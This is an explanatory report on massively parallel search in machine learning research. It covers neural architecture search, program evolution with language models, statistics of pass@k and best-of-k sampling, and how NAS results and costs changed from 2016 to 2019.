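# Returns to Massively Parallel Search in Machine Learning Research

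## What a parallel search consists of

Machine learning research proceeds mostly by experiment. A researcher picks a model design, trains the model on data, measures how well it does on examples it has not seen, and uses the result to decide what to try next. In a parallel search, the researcher instead starts hundreds or thousands of experiments at the same time, each with a different design, and keeps the design that scores best. Researchers have found network designs, learning algorithms and mathematical constructions in this way.

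A parallel search uses computation in place of human thought by trying many candidates at once. A candidate can be a network design, a program or a finished solution. How much sequential insight can this replace, and how long do extra tries keep improving the results? The returns flatten when each doubling of the number of tries adds less than the doubling before. How soon that happens depends a good deal on how people set up the search.

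### Four parts, on one example

Suppose a team wants a better image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, and has 100 graphics processors (GPUs) free for one night. It trains 100 variants overnight and keeps one. Like any parallel search, this one has a search space, a way of proposing candidates, an evaluator and a rule for picking the winner.

The search space is the set of candidates that the search can reach, which its designers fix in advance. Suppose the team settles on six convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and leaves open the height, width and number of filters in each layer. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) offered four options for each of these three settings. That gives 64 possible layers and about 69 billion six-layer networks. The team tries 100 of them in the night. The search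 can never reach a network with another kind of layer, however many processors the team adds. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2019) points out that prior knowledge of what works makes a space smaller and easier to search, but also brings in a human bias that may rule out designs beyond what people already know.

The team needs a method for choosing which 100 of the 69 billion possible networks to try. The simplest is to draw each network's eighteen settings at random. The team could also vary a network that already works, or let another model choose.

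The evaluator is the automatic procedure that scores a candidate. Here it trains the network on 45,000 labelled photographs and counts how many of another 5,000 the network gets right, which takes, say, eight hours. That time limits how many candidates the team can try, so designers of searches look for faster evaluators that use shorter training, smaller pictures or fewer examples. A faster evaluator helps only to the extent that it ranks candidates in the same order as the slower one. Some questions have no automatic evaluator. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves programs, and puts tasks that need experiments by hand outside its scope.

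The rule for picking the winner is easy to overlook. Elsken and colleagues do not list it among the three parts of a search, perhaps because "keep the best score" seems to need no discussion. But accuracy measured on 5,000 photographs has some error. If each of the 100 networks were truly right 95% of the time, chance alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, and the top score would go to a lucky network. This error, called selection noise, makes a winner look better than it is. Careful researchers therefore keep some data out of the search. Zoph and Le computed test accuracy only once, for the network that scored best on the data used to guide the search.

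### Four families of search

Neural architecture search looks for a neural network's layout, meaning the number of layers, their types, and the connections between them. Its modern form dates from 2016. Evolutionary versions go back to 1989, but according to Elsken and colleagues, Zoph and Le's work made the subject mainstream.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched over whole learning algorithms rather than layouts. It represented each algorithm as a short program built from a set of 65 elementary operations, such as multiplying a vector by a number. An evolutionary algorithm proposed new programs by copying a good one and changing the copy at random.

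Language models began to take over the rewriting of programs in 2023. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which a language model receives two of the better programs found so far and writes a new one. AlphaEvolve later extended the approach from single functions to entire code files.

Repeated agent attempts date from 2024, when the benchmark MLE-bench gave researchers a common set of machine learning tasks for testing agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own. The tasks come from competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. An attempt is one complete run at a task, started from scratch, and researchers can make as many as their budget allows.

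### Independent sampling and adaptive search

Independent sampling draws candidates without using the results of earlier ones. The team's single night is an example, because all 100 networks are already in training before any score exists. Adaptive search uses the results of earlier candidates to propose new ones. The team would be searching adaptively if it trained the same 100 networks over five nights, 20 a night, and after the first night made each new batch by varying the best so far.

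Parallel searches differ in how much they adapt to earlier results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares more elaborate systems with two simple procedures. In the first, a language model writes many programs from the same prompt and the researchers keep the best. This is independent sampling, with nothing to tune. In the second, the model writes programs in batches, and the prompt for each new batch includes a few randomly chosen programs that ran successfully. Scores don't affect which programs are chosen, so the only information passed between batches is which programs ran and what they look like.

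Evolutionary search uses the scores of earlier trials by making high scorers parents more often. Zoph and Le trained the proposer itself, a small recurrent network called the controller that writes out a design one setting at a time. After each batch of trained networks, the controller's parameters shift in proportion to R − b, where R is a reward based on a network's accuracy and b is a moving average of earlier accuracies. The settings behind an above-average network therefore become more likely.

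If only the number of candidates matters, using earlier results can never hurt in principle. *Failing to Explore* (2026), a paper on language models in interactive tasks, proves this for two kinds of search problem. If p parallel threads make N/p queries each, a single thread with all N queries could make exactly the same queries, so the best single-thread strategy does at least as well as the parallel one. But the proof concerns the best possible strategy, and real proposers fall short of it. A proposer that settles early on a mediocre idea may use the rest of its budget refining it, a problem that independent draws avoid. Gideoni and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why plain sampling sometimes beat a more sequential system in their tests.

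### Width and depth

Width is how many candidates a search works on at once, and depth is how many steps build on one another. The team could run its 100 trainings all in one night (width 100, depth 1), 20 a night for five nights, or one a night for 100 nights. Independent sampling has depth 1 whatever its width. Adaptive search needs a depth greater than 1, but it can also be wide.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) writes the trade-off between width and depth as B = k × t, where B is the total number of proposals, k is the number of separate runs and t is the number of successive proposals in each run. Its budget of 8,000 proposals allows 40 runs of 200 steps. The runs, whose number is the width of the search, share no information, and the researcher keeps the best result from all of them. Best-of-k works the same way, with an agent making k independent attempts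 and the researcher keeping the one that scores best on the selection data. Each attempt can still be deep, since the agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries again.

A single run of evolution with a large population has both width and depth. In Real and colleagues' search, each process held between 100 and 1,000 programs and repeated a cycle, which gave the search its depth. Each cycle deleted the oldest program, drew ten others at random, copied the best of the ten and, nine times out of ten, mutated the copy. For width, typically between 100 and 1,000 processes ran in parallel and exchanged programs through a central server.

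The depth follows from the deletion rule. Ignoring the exchanges, no program in a population of 1,000 survives more than 1,000 cycles, so every program left after a million cycles comes from a chain of roughly 1,000 or more successive copies. At the team's speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, a million cycles take two to eight minutes.

So many rounds are possible only because each evaluation takes so little compute. Zoph and Le trained a full network for each evaluation. They trained 800 networks at a time and 12,800 before choosing one, or about 16 rounds.

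Extra machines can also make a search deeper if they shorten each evaluation. Novikov and colleagues allow for evaluations of around 100 compute-hours. One machine takes more than four days to run such an evaluation, so it can complete only one step in a week. If the evaluation is spread over 100 machines, it takes an hour, and they can complete 168 steps in a row in the same week.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes another arrangement. Many networks start training at once with random training settings. From time to time, a network that is performing worse than others copies the weights and settings of a better one, alters the settings slightly, and continues training. The search adapts many times but takes no more wall-clock time than one ordinary training run.

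### Units of budget

People measure the resources a search uses in at least four units. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. Elsken and colleagues report that Zoph and Le used 800 processors for three to four weeks, or 16,800 to 22,400 GPU-days. The number of evaluations counts candidates, regardless of the resources each one uses. Dollars spent on model calls matter when a language model proposes or scores candidates. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that testing one agent design typically costs between 1 and 10 dollars. The fourth unit is wall-clock hours, the time a person waits.

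Whether independent sampling or adaptive search looks better can depend on the unit used to measure resources. In this invented example, the classifier team now uses a language model to propose networks, and both methods reach the same accuracy using the following resources.

| Unit | Independent sampling, all at once on 100 GPUs | Adaptive search, one at a time on 1 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 100 | 40 |
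| GPU-days | 33 | 13 |
| Model-call dollars | 2 | 8 |
| Wall-clock hours | 8 | 320 |

Adaptive search needs fewer than half the training runs and GPU-days, but its total cost for model calls is four times as high because every prompt includes earlier programs. It also takes nearly two weeks instead of a night. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for language models that search through lines of reasoning: parallel search finishes sooner than sequential search but wastes more computation.

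Counting only samples can make two searches look far more different in size than they are. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch used millions of language-model samples, while thousands suffice for AlphaEvolve, a difference of about a thousandfold. But FunSearch used a small, fast model and needed evaluations of at most 20 minutes on one ordinary processor, whereas AlphaEvolve uses much stronger models and may take 100 compute-hours to evaluate one program. At those limits, a million FunSearch samples would take about 333,000 processor-hours to evaluate, and 3,000 AlphaEvolve samples would take 300,000 compute-hours, some of them on more expensive hardware. Both systems presumably used much less computation than these limits allow, but the thousandfold gap in samples clearly does not carry over to computation.

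Two runs that use the same number of GPU-hours can still differ in how they spread that compute over time. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent system on eight GPUs, so three hours use the same 24 GPU-hours as a full day on one GPU. A chart plotted against GPU-hours places both runs at the same position on that axis, although the one-GPU run has eight times as many hours for steps that must happen in sequence.

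### What a comparison with people must hold fixed

In human-guided iteration, people run a small number of experiments in sequence and choose each one based on the last. In the terms above, it is a narrow and deep adaptive search with a person as the proposer. Jaderberg and colleagues class hand tuning as sequential optimisation, which they say generally gives the best solutions but needs many training runs one after another, often too many when each run is long.

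A fair comparison between a human researcher and a wide search must use the same evaluator and data for both, and allow both the same number of checks against the final test set. A researcher who checks thirty versions against the test set and reports the best has carried out a small search of their own. Both sides also need the same number of attempts at the whole project. If a team launches five searches and publishes the best, that result should be compared with the best of five human projects, with failed projects counted among the five.

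Starting knowledge is harder to equalise. A person begins with years of reading, and a search may get the same knowledge from its designers. Gideoni and colleagues reproduce the standard prompt that one program-search system uses for packing circles into a square. The prompt includes the best known result and suggestions to mix circle sizes and try hybrid layouts. Hints like these contribute to whatever the search finds, so the budget should include the time people spent writing them, as well as the time spent on the evaluator and the search space. Real and colleagues similarly argue that narrow search spaces take so much care to design that they undermine the aim of saving researchers' time.

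The search space is probably the most awkward thing to hold fixed. A person who notices that all the good networks use the largest filters allowed will add larger ones, and much of what people call insight consists of such moves. A comparison that forbids them tests only how well the person chooses from options somebody else set. If the rules allow them, the person may win because they had better options, whether or not they searched them well. Running the comparison both ways would separate the two effects, but it would require doing the human side twice.

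## Measuring what extra attempts add

A researcher judges a wide search by plotting the result against the number of attempts and looking at how the curve bends. The mathematics depends on whether attempts simply pass or fail, as a program does on its tests, or earn a score, such as accuracy.

### Pass or fail, on one task and on many

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.5, eight attempts include a success 99.6% of the time. If p is 0.02, eight attempts include one only 15% of the time, and 64 attempts 73% of the time. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by 1 − p, so on a single task that chance shrinks exponentially.

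Tasks in a benchmark differ in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all of them. In an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, a 2% chance on each of 30, and no chance on the other 50. Its pass@1 is 10.6%. If every task had 10.6% odds, pass@8 would be about 59%, but it is actually about 24%. The formula is concave in p for more than one attempt, so uneven odds always give a lower average than equal odds with the same mean. Most of the extra attempts go to tasks that the agent has already solved or will never solve.

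| Attempts per task | Pass@k | Gain from the last doubling (points) | Extra attempts per additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | | |
| 2 | 16.2% | 5.6 | 18 |
| 4 | 21.1% | 4.9 | 41 |
| 8 | 24.4% | 3.3 | 120 |
| 16 | 28.3% | 3.9 | 206 |
| 32 | 34.3% | 6.0 | 267 |
| 64 | 41.8% | 7.5 | 428 |
| 128 | 47.7% | 6.0 | 1,070 |
| 256 | 49.8% | 2.1 | 6,120 |

The 20 easy tasks account for most of the early rise, contributing 9.9 of the 13.8 points that the benchmark score gains between one and eight attempts. By eight attempts the agent has solved nearly all of them, and the curve seems to flatten. The gain per doubling of attempts then grows again as the agent starts to solve the 30 hard tasks, and it shrinks for good only as the curve nears its 50% ceiling.

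Extra attempts can make up for a weaker model in the same way. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a Qwen language model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, further training that rewards successful attempts. On 507 simulated business tasks in five areas, the tuned model's single-attempt success rate was 4 to 15 percentage points higher, depending on the area. At five attempts the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at 20 it had almost vanished. The tuning seems to have raised the odds of solving tasks the model could already solve. A few retries with the untuned model would have solved about as many tasks, provided somebody could tell which retry had worked.

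### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows p, so researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The obvious step is to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that this consistently underestimates pass@k. They used a different estimator for each task:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

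Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the share of groups of k runs that contain only failures. With ten runs and one success, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five exclude the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The obvious method gives 41%. Over many repetitions, the estimator that uses the fraction averages to the true value.

The estimator works only when k is no larger than n, and it becomes unreliable as k approaches n. At k = n it gives 100% for a task with any success and 0% for a task with none. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) worked out that the variance is p(1 − p)/n for pass@1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) for pass@n. For a task with p = 0.02 and 64 runs, the standard error is under 2 points at k = 1 and about 45 points at k = 64. For the average over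 the invented benchmark, the standard error grows from 0.3 points to 2.4.

Kazdan and colleagues also proved that, for any task with both successes and failures, the estimate at one value of k determines the estimate at every other. Every point on a curve from one pool of runs therefore reflects the same measurement, so the curve's smoothness is not evidence of its accuracy.

For tasks with no successes, the estimator gives 0% at every k, but as Milletarì and Kundu point out, this doesn't establish that p is zero. A task with p = 0.02 has a 72% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so after 16 runs, about 22 of the 30 hard tasks in the invented benchmark would have no successes, just like the 50 impossible ones.

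More runs also cannot replace more tasks. For a benchmark that samples a larger population of tasks, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as (τ² + the mean of p(1 − p)/n) / M, where M is the number of tasks and τ² is the variance of p between them. Extra runs shrink only the second term. On the invented benchmark, the standard error is 3.1 points with one run per task and 2.0 points with 64, and further runs would barely lower it. Counting every run as an independent task understates the standard error. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, that mistake gave 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

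### Why coverage follows a power law

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made repeated sampling a prominent subject with *Large Language Monkeys*, in which they drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from open models of the time. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, which is called pass@k for coding tasks. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub bug reports, the coverage of an agent built on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, but the comparison favours repeated attempts because the same tests were used to select the correct answer and to grade it.

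Most of their curves roughly fit −log(coverage) = a × k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are positive constants. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the unsolved share (0.051 at 95% coverage), so the unsolved share falls roughly as a power of k. With b = 0.3, each doubling of attempts solves about a fifth of the remaining problems, and halving the remainder takes about ten times as many attempts. The fit was poor in some cases, particularly on formal mathematics problems.

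A power law is a strange result because each task follows an exponential. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed both patterns in the same data, from a family of models attempting 128 mathematics problems. With more attempts, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average across problems fell as a power law.

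How fast the unsolved share falls depends on how p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies across tasks. After k attempts, a model has almost surely solved the tasks whose p is well above 1/k and almost surely not solved those whose p is well below it, so the unsolved share is close to the share of tasks with p below about 1/k. If the share of tasks with p below x shrinks like x^b as x approaches zero, the unsolved share shrinks like k^(−b). For example, when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1).

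Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a concentration of tasks with success rates near zero is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. The exponent b describes the mix of tasks for a given model, and a small b means that many are nearly impossible for it. The law must break down if some tasks are completely impossible for the model. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on the programming problems, and none solved any of them in 10,000 attempts.

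### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

The usual forecast fits a straight line to a curve on logarithmic axes and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues object that ordinary line fitting doesn't apply, because the points on the curve have correlated errors and differ in precision. The early part of the curve may also have the wrong slope for predicting the rest. If the unsolved share is the sum of a large term that shrinks fast with more attempts and a small one that shrinks slowly, a short experiment mainly measures the large term, while only the small one matters later. In their tests, the fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

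Their alternative assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits it to the raw counts of successes and failures. They give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes, because results at large k depend mostly on the hardest tasks. They used roughly one to a hundred samples per problem to forecast results for up to 1,000 attempts, then checked the forecasts against 10,000 recorded samples. Their method gave the most accurate forecasts across the models and datasets they tried. It requires independent attempts, which rules out agents that learn from earlier failures. A beta distribution also assumes that no task has a p of exactly zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase, even if the true ceiling is lower.

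A researcher who runs every task once can't tell how much extra attempts would help, however many tasks they add. Suppose the success rate is 10.6%. Each task might have a 10.6% chance of success, or the agent might always solve 10.6% of the tasks and never solve the rest. Pass@8 is 59% in the first case and 10.6% in the second.

Singh and Singh (2026) show in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that when researchers pool the success counts from n runs per task, the counts determine pass@k up to k = n. For larger k, the counts generally leave a range of possible values, which researchers can narrow by running each task more times but not by adding tasks.

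Singh and Singh measured the range on Brown and colleagues' data. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics problems, the unsolved share at 1,000 attempts was 6.7%. Results from 16 runs per task, even on an unlimited number of similar tasks, would have been consistent with any share from 0.09% to 16.8%. With 64 runs per task, the range narrowed to 6.6–6.8%. These ranges exclude ordinary sampling error, which adds considerably more uncertainty on a real benchmark of 100 to 150 tasks.

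The beta method was also tested on four combinations of model and benchmark, and it overestimated the unsolved share by 6% to 43% on three of them. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, its forecast was about 200 times too low. One of the 127 problems had a success rate of 13 in 10,000 while all the others were above 20%, and a smooth curve fits such an outlier badly.

Extrapolating by eye calls for the same caution. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 OpenAI system, on hard mathematics problems. The system's pass@k rose from 27% to 34%, 40%, 45% and 49% as the attempts doubled from 1 to 16. Each gain was about a point smaller than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that further doublings might add another 6 points. That estimate is reasonable if few problems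 have success rates much below one in sixteen. On the invented benchmark, the same method would have put the ceiling below 30% after eight attempts, but the actual ceiling is 50%.

### Recognising a success

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, but a user with 64 answers still has to find the right one. Proof checkers and good test suites can do this automatically. For the mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, the answer a scoring model preferred, and a combination of the two. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, Llama-3-8B's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting fails because correct answers can be too rare to be the most common. When an agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt solves a task in 64 attempts, typically only one or two of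 its answers are correct.

Better checkers could probably recover some of the difference. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers to the school arithmetic problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them, so correct answers usually came with reasoning a checker could use.

Automatic checkers make mistakes, and extra attempts give those mistakes more chances to occur. If a wrong program passes the tests one time in 200, an agent that can't solve a task will still appear to have solved it 27% of the time after 64 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that test suites gave inconsistent results on 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems.

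Two equal scores can have different practical value. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the hardest tier of problems, and that ten runs of the ordinary GPT-5.4 together also reached 38%. The ten-run score counts a problem as solved if any of the ten answers was correct. A user without the answer key would have to choose among the ten answers, and would probably score lower.

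### The best of k scores

When attempts earn scores, the gain from extra attempts is how far the best of k scores is expected to lie above the average. For normally distributed scores, John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the expected maximum as the exact integral k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx, where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integral has to be evaluated numerically.

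The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is expected to fall 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, according to a University of Washington table. For larger numbers of draws k, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln k) + 0.942)^4, which yields 2.34 for 64 draws and 3.04 for 512. An agent that averages 70% accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points would reach about 72.8% with eight attempts, 74.7% with 64 and 76.1% with 512, so the last 1.4 points take 448 more attempts.

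These gains are proportional to the standard deviation, so how much the attempts vary matters as much as how many there are. Doubling the standard deviation without lowering the average would raise the best of eight attempts about as much as going from 8 to 256 attempts.

Scores do not always follow a normal distribution, so the table below adds a uniformly distributed score, which has a hard upper limit, and a heavy-tailed score, for which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³. It shows how many standard deviations the expected best score lies above the average.

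| Attempts | Bounded (evenly spread) | Normal | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| 64 | 1.68 | 2.34 | 4.53 |
| 512 | 1.73 | 3.04 | 10.78 |

With the bounded score, the best of 64 is already close to the limit of 1.73. With the heavy-tailed score, every eightfold increase in attempts roughly doubles the best score, so the best score does not level off. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so searches near that limit presumably behave like the bounded case. Heavy tails are more plausible where a rare attempt finds a much better approach. At eight attempts the three columns are almost the same, so a small pilot is little help in predicting how a large search will go. All three columns leave out selection noise.

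### A checklist for reading a curve

- Is the axis for attempts logarithmic? On such an axis, a straight rising line means an equal gain per doubling, so each equal gain costs twice as much as the one before. On an ordinary axis, the same data bend over sharply and can look like a plateau.
- How far do the observations go? If k is larger than the number of runs per task, the curve is a forecast that depends on assumptions about the hardest tasks. Even within the observed range, k attempts reveal little about tasks with success rates well below 1/k.
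- What do the error bars cover? They should include the choice of tasks as well as the luck of the runs, and for pass@k they should usually be wider at the right-hand end than at k = 1.
- Could someone recognise the success without the answer? If the final marking also picked the winner, the curve is an upper limit on what a user would get.
- What does each doubling cost? In Brown and colleagues' study, one DeepSeek attempt at a SWE-bench Lite problem cost $0.0072. Five attempts at each of the 300 problems cost $10.80 and solved 29.6% of them, against 24% for a single attempt with GPT-4o at $39. At the same price, 250 attempts at each problem would cost $540. Each additional solved problem costs about $0.21 between one and five attempts, and about $6.70 between five and 250.

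## Choosing the search space: the evidence from neural architecture search

The gain from extra candidates depends on how much they differ in quality, and the choice of search space determines much of that variation. Neural architecture search provides the most direct evidence. From 2016 on, many teams searched for image classifiers on the same dataset, with budgets from a few GPU-hours to more than 20,000 GPU-days. Other researchers then measured how well networks drawn at random from the same search spaces performed.

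The dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Researchers measure training time in epochs, each of which is one pass through the training photographs.

### Zoph and Le's search, step by step

Zoph and Le ran a loop with four steps:

1. For each layer, the controller picks the filter height, the filter width and the number of filters, then picks which earlier layers feed into this one through skip connections. Each choice depends on the choices before it.
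2. A GPU trains this network, called the child network, for 50 epochs.
3. The reward is the child's highest validation accuracy over the last five epochs, cubed. Cubing stretches differences near the top: accuracies of 94% and 95% become rewards of 0.831 and 0.857.
4. The rewards update the controller, and the loop starts again.

A hundred copies of the controller each proposed eight networks at a time, one for each of the 800 GPUs. The first networks had six layers, and the depth rose by two after every 1,600 networks. After 12,800 networks, Zoph and Le took the network with the best validation accuracy, ran a small grid search over its learning rate and similar settings, and trained it to convergence with the best settings. They did this for more than one search space.

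| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, 15 layers, no strides or pooling | 4.2 | 5.50% |
| Searched, 20 layers, with strides | 2.5 | 6.01% |
| Searched, 39 layers, with pooling | 7.1 | 4.47% |
| The same with 40 more filters per layer | 37.4 | 3.65% |
| DenseNet (human design) | 27.2 | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC (human design) | 25.6 | 3.46% |

Letting the controller choose strides, the steps by which a filter moves across the image, made the search space larger and the result slightly worse. The bigger improvements followed changes that people made. For the 39-layer network, Zoph and Le allowed two pooling layers, which shrink the image, had the controller design 13 blocks of three layers each, and let it choose narrower layers. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which multiplied the parameters by about five and cut errors by nearly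 a fifth. The resulting network slightly outperformed one version of DenseNet, the strongest hand-designed family at the time, but fell short of a newer version.

The same loop also designed a recurrent cell, the unit that language models of the time applied to each word in turn. The models were scored on the Penn Treebank, a small body of English text, by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. The search space held about 6 × 10^16 cells, of which the controller could try 15,000. The best model from the search reached 62.4, against 66.0 for the best human design, but it had 54 million parameters and the human design had 24 million. With 25 million parameters, the searched cell scored 64.0, so its lead at similar size was about 2 points.

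That lead didn't last. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) lists a 24-million-parameter model that scored 57.3 with the LSTM, a cell that people designed in 1997. Better regularisation, meaning training methods that keep a network from memorising its data, had improved the LSTM's score by more than switching to the searched cell had. The searched cell did have some value outside its own test, since Zoph and Le put it into Google's translation system without retuning anything and gained 0.5 points of BLEU, a standard translation score.

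### Searching for a cell: NASNet and AmoebaNet

A search over whole networks on CIFAR-10 produces a network designed for that dataset. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) wanted a design that would also work on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, where a direct search would have taken far too much computation. They noticed that the best hand-designed networks repeat one small module many times, so they searched only for the designs of two modules, a normal cell that keeps the picture's size and a reduction cell that halves its height and width. They chose the number and order of cells and the number of filters by hand.

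Each cell has five blocks, and the controller makes five choices per block: two inputs, an operation to apply to each input, and a way to combine the results. The team chose the 13 available operations from those common in published networks. The fifty choices for two cells allow about 5 × 10^36 combinations, many of them equivalent. Zoph and Le's space of image networks is far larger, with roughly 10^58 designs at 15 layers, counting every choice of filters and skip connections. Almost every design in the cell space also resembles a network that an expert might have drawn.

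The search trained 20,000 small networks for 20 epochs each on about 500 GPUs over four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. The team then trained the best 250 to convergence. Zoph and colleagues estimate that this was about seven times as efficient as the 2016 search after allowing for faster processors. The 2,000 GPU-days exclude the small preliminary experiments they ran to settle on the space.

The best design, NASNet-A, reached 2.40% error on CIFAR-10 in its largest version, against 2.56% for Shake-Shake, a hand-designed network of about the same size. Both were trained with cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image. Without cutout, Shake-Shake had the lower error, 2.86% against 2.97%. On ImageNet, NASNet-A classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design, with 28% less computation. SENet, a hand-designed network not yet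 published, had the same accuracy but used nearly twice as much computation as NASNet-A. NASNet-A's advantage was clearest among networks small enough for phones, where its accuracy was 74.0%, against 70.6% and 70.9% for the two leading human designs.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept the cells but replaced the controller with evolution. It used the same kind of cycle as AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real later led, with a population of 100 trained networks. Each cycle compared 25 of them, changed one connection or operation in a copy of the best, and trained the copy for 25 epochs. A run of 20,000 networks took 450 GPUs about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days.

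They also ran the comparison that the earlier papers lacked the budget for. Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search each got five full runs with the same code for building and training networks, about 47,000 GPU-days in total. Evolution led early and reached half of its maximum accuracy in roughly half the time. Later, evolution and reinforcement learning approached the same accuracy, and both stayed ahead of random search.

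At matching size, the evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, had 3.34% error on CIFAR-10 against NASNet-A's 3.41%, and 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet against 82.7%. Two quite different search methods, with 20,000 networks each, had produced nearly the same results, which suggests that the search space and training recipe determined the results and that neither method had much left to find in that space. Real and colleagues then enlarged AmoebaNet-A by hand from 87 million to 469 million parameters, which raised its ImageNet accuracy to 83.9%, a gain about ten times as large as that from changing the search method.

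### How the cost fell

Zoph and Le used about 1.75 GPU-days per network, and the NASNet search used 0.1. Since the NASNet search trained more networks, its entire reduction in total compute came from using less compute to evaluate each one. Later methods reduced the compute per candidate much further by no longer training candidates one by one.

ENAS, which Pham, Guan and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains one large network that contains every candidate as a sub-network. Through weight sharing, a new candidate takes its weights from the large network and needs no training of its own. DARTS, by Liu, Simonyan and Yang, removed the step of proposing candidates. Each connection in the large network starts as a weighted mixture of all the available operations, gradient descent adjusts the mixture along with the ordinary weights, and at the end the search keeps the operations with the largest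 shares. GDAS, which Dong and Yang described in *Searching for a Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019), trains one sampled sub-network at each step instead of the whole mixture.

The table gives published results. Except for Zoph and Le's, all of them use cutout.

| Search | How it scored candidates | GPU-days | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Trained each one | 22,400 | 37.4 | 3.65% |
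| NASNet-A | Trained each one briefly | 2,000 | 3.3 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Trained each one briefly | 3,150 | 2.8 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Shared weights | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent on a mixture | 5 | 3.3 | 2.76% |
| GDAS | Gradient descent on samples | 0.17 | 2.5 | 2.82% |

GDAS came within 0.2 points of NASNet-A with about 12,000 times less computation. The last 0.2 or 0.3 points took thousands of GPU-days, so the curve of performance against computation is very flat. This comparison does not show that four GPU-hours would have been enough in 2016, because several other things changed along with the budget.

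The later searches started from a better space. ENAS, DARTS and GDAS all search for cells, a layout that NASNet's designers had already worked out. According to Li and Talwalkar, four of the operations that DARTS chose from on CIFAR-10 were separable convolutions, a type of filter that needs little computation and appeared often in NASNet's best cells. Some findings from the compute-heavy searches had become starting assumptions for later searches that used far less compute.

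Training recipes had also changed since Zoph and Le, who did not use cutout. Cutout alone reduced the error of the 3.3-million-parameter NASNet-A from 3.41% to 2.65%, a gain more than four times the gap between NASNet-A and GDAS.

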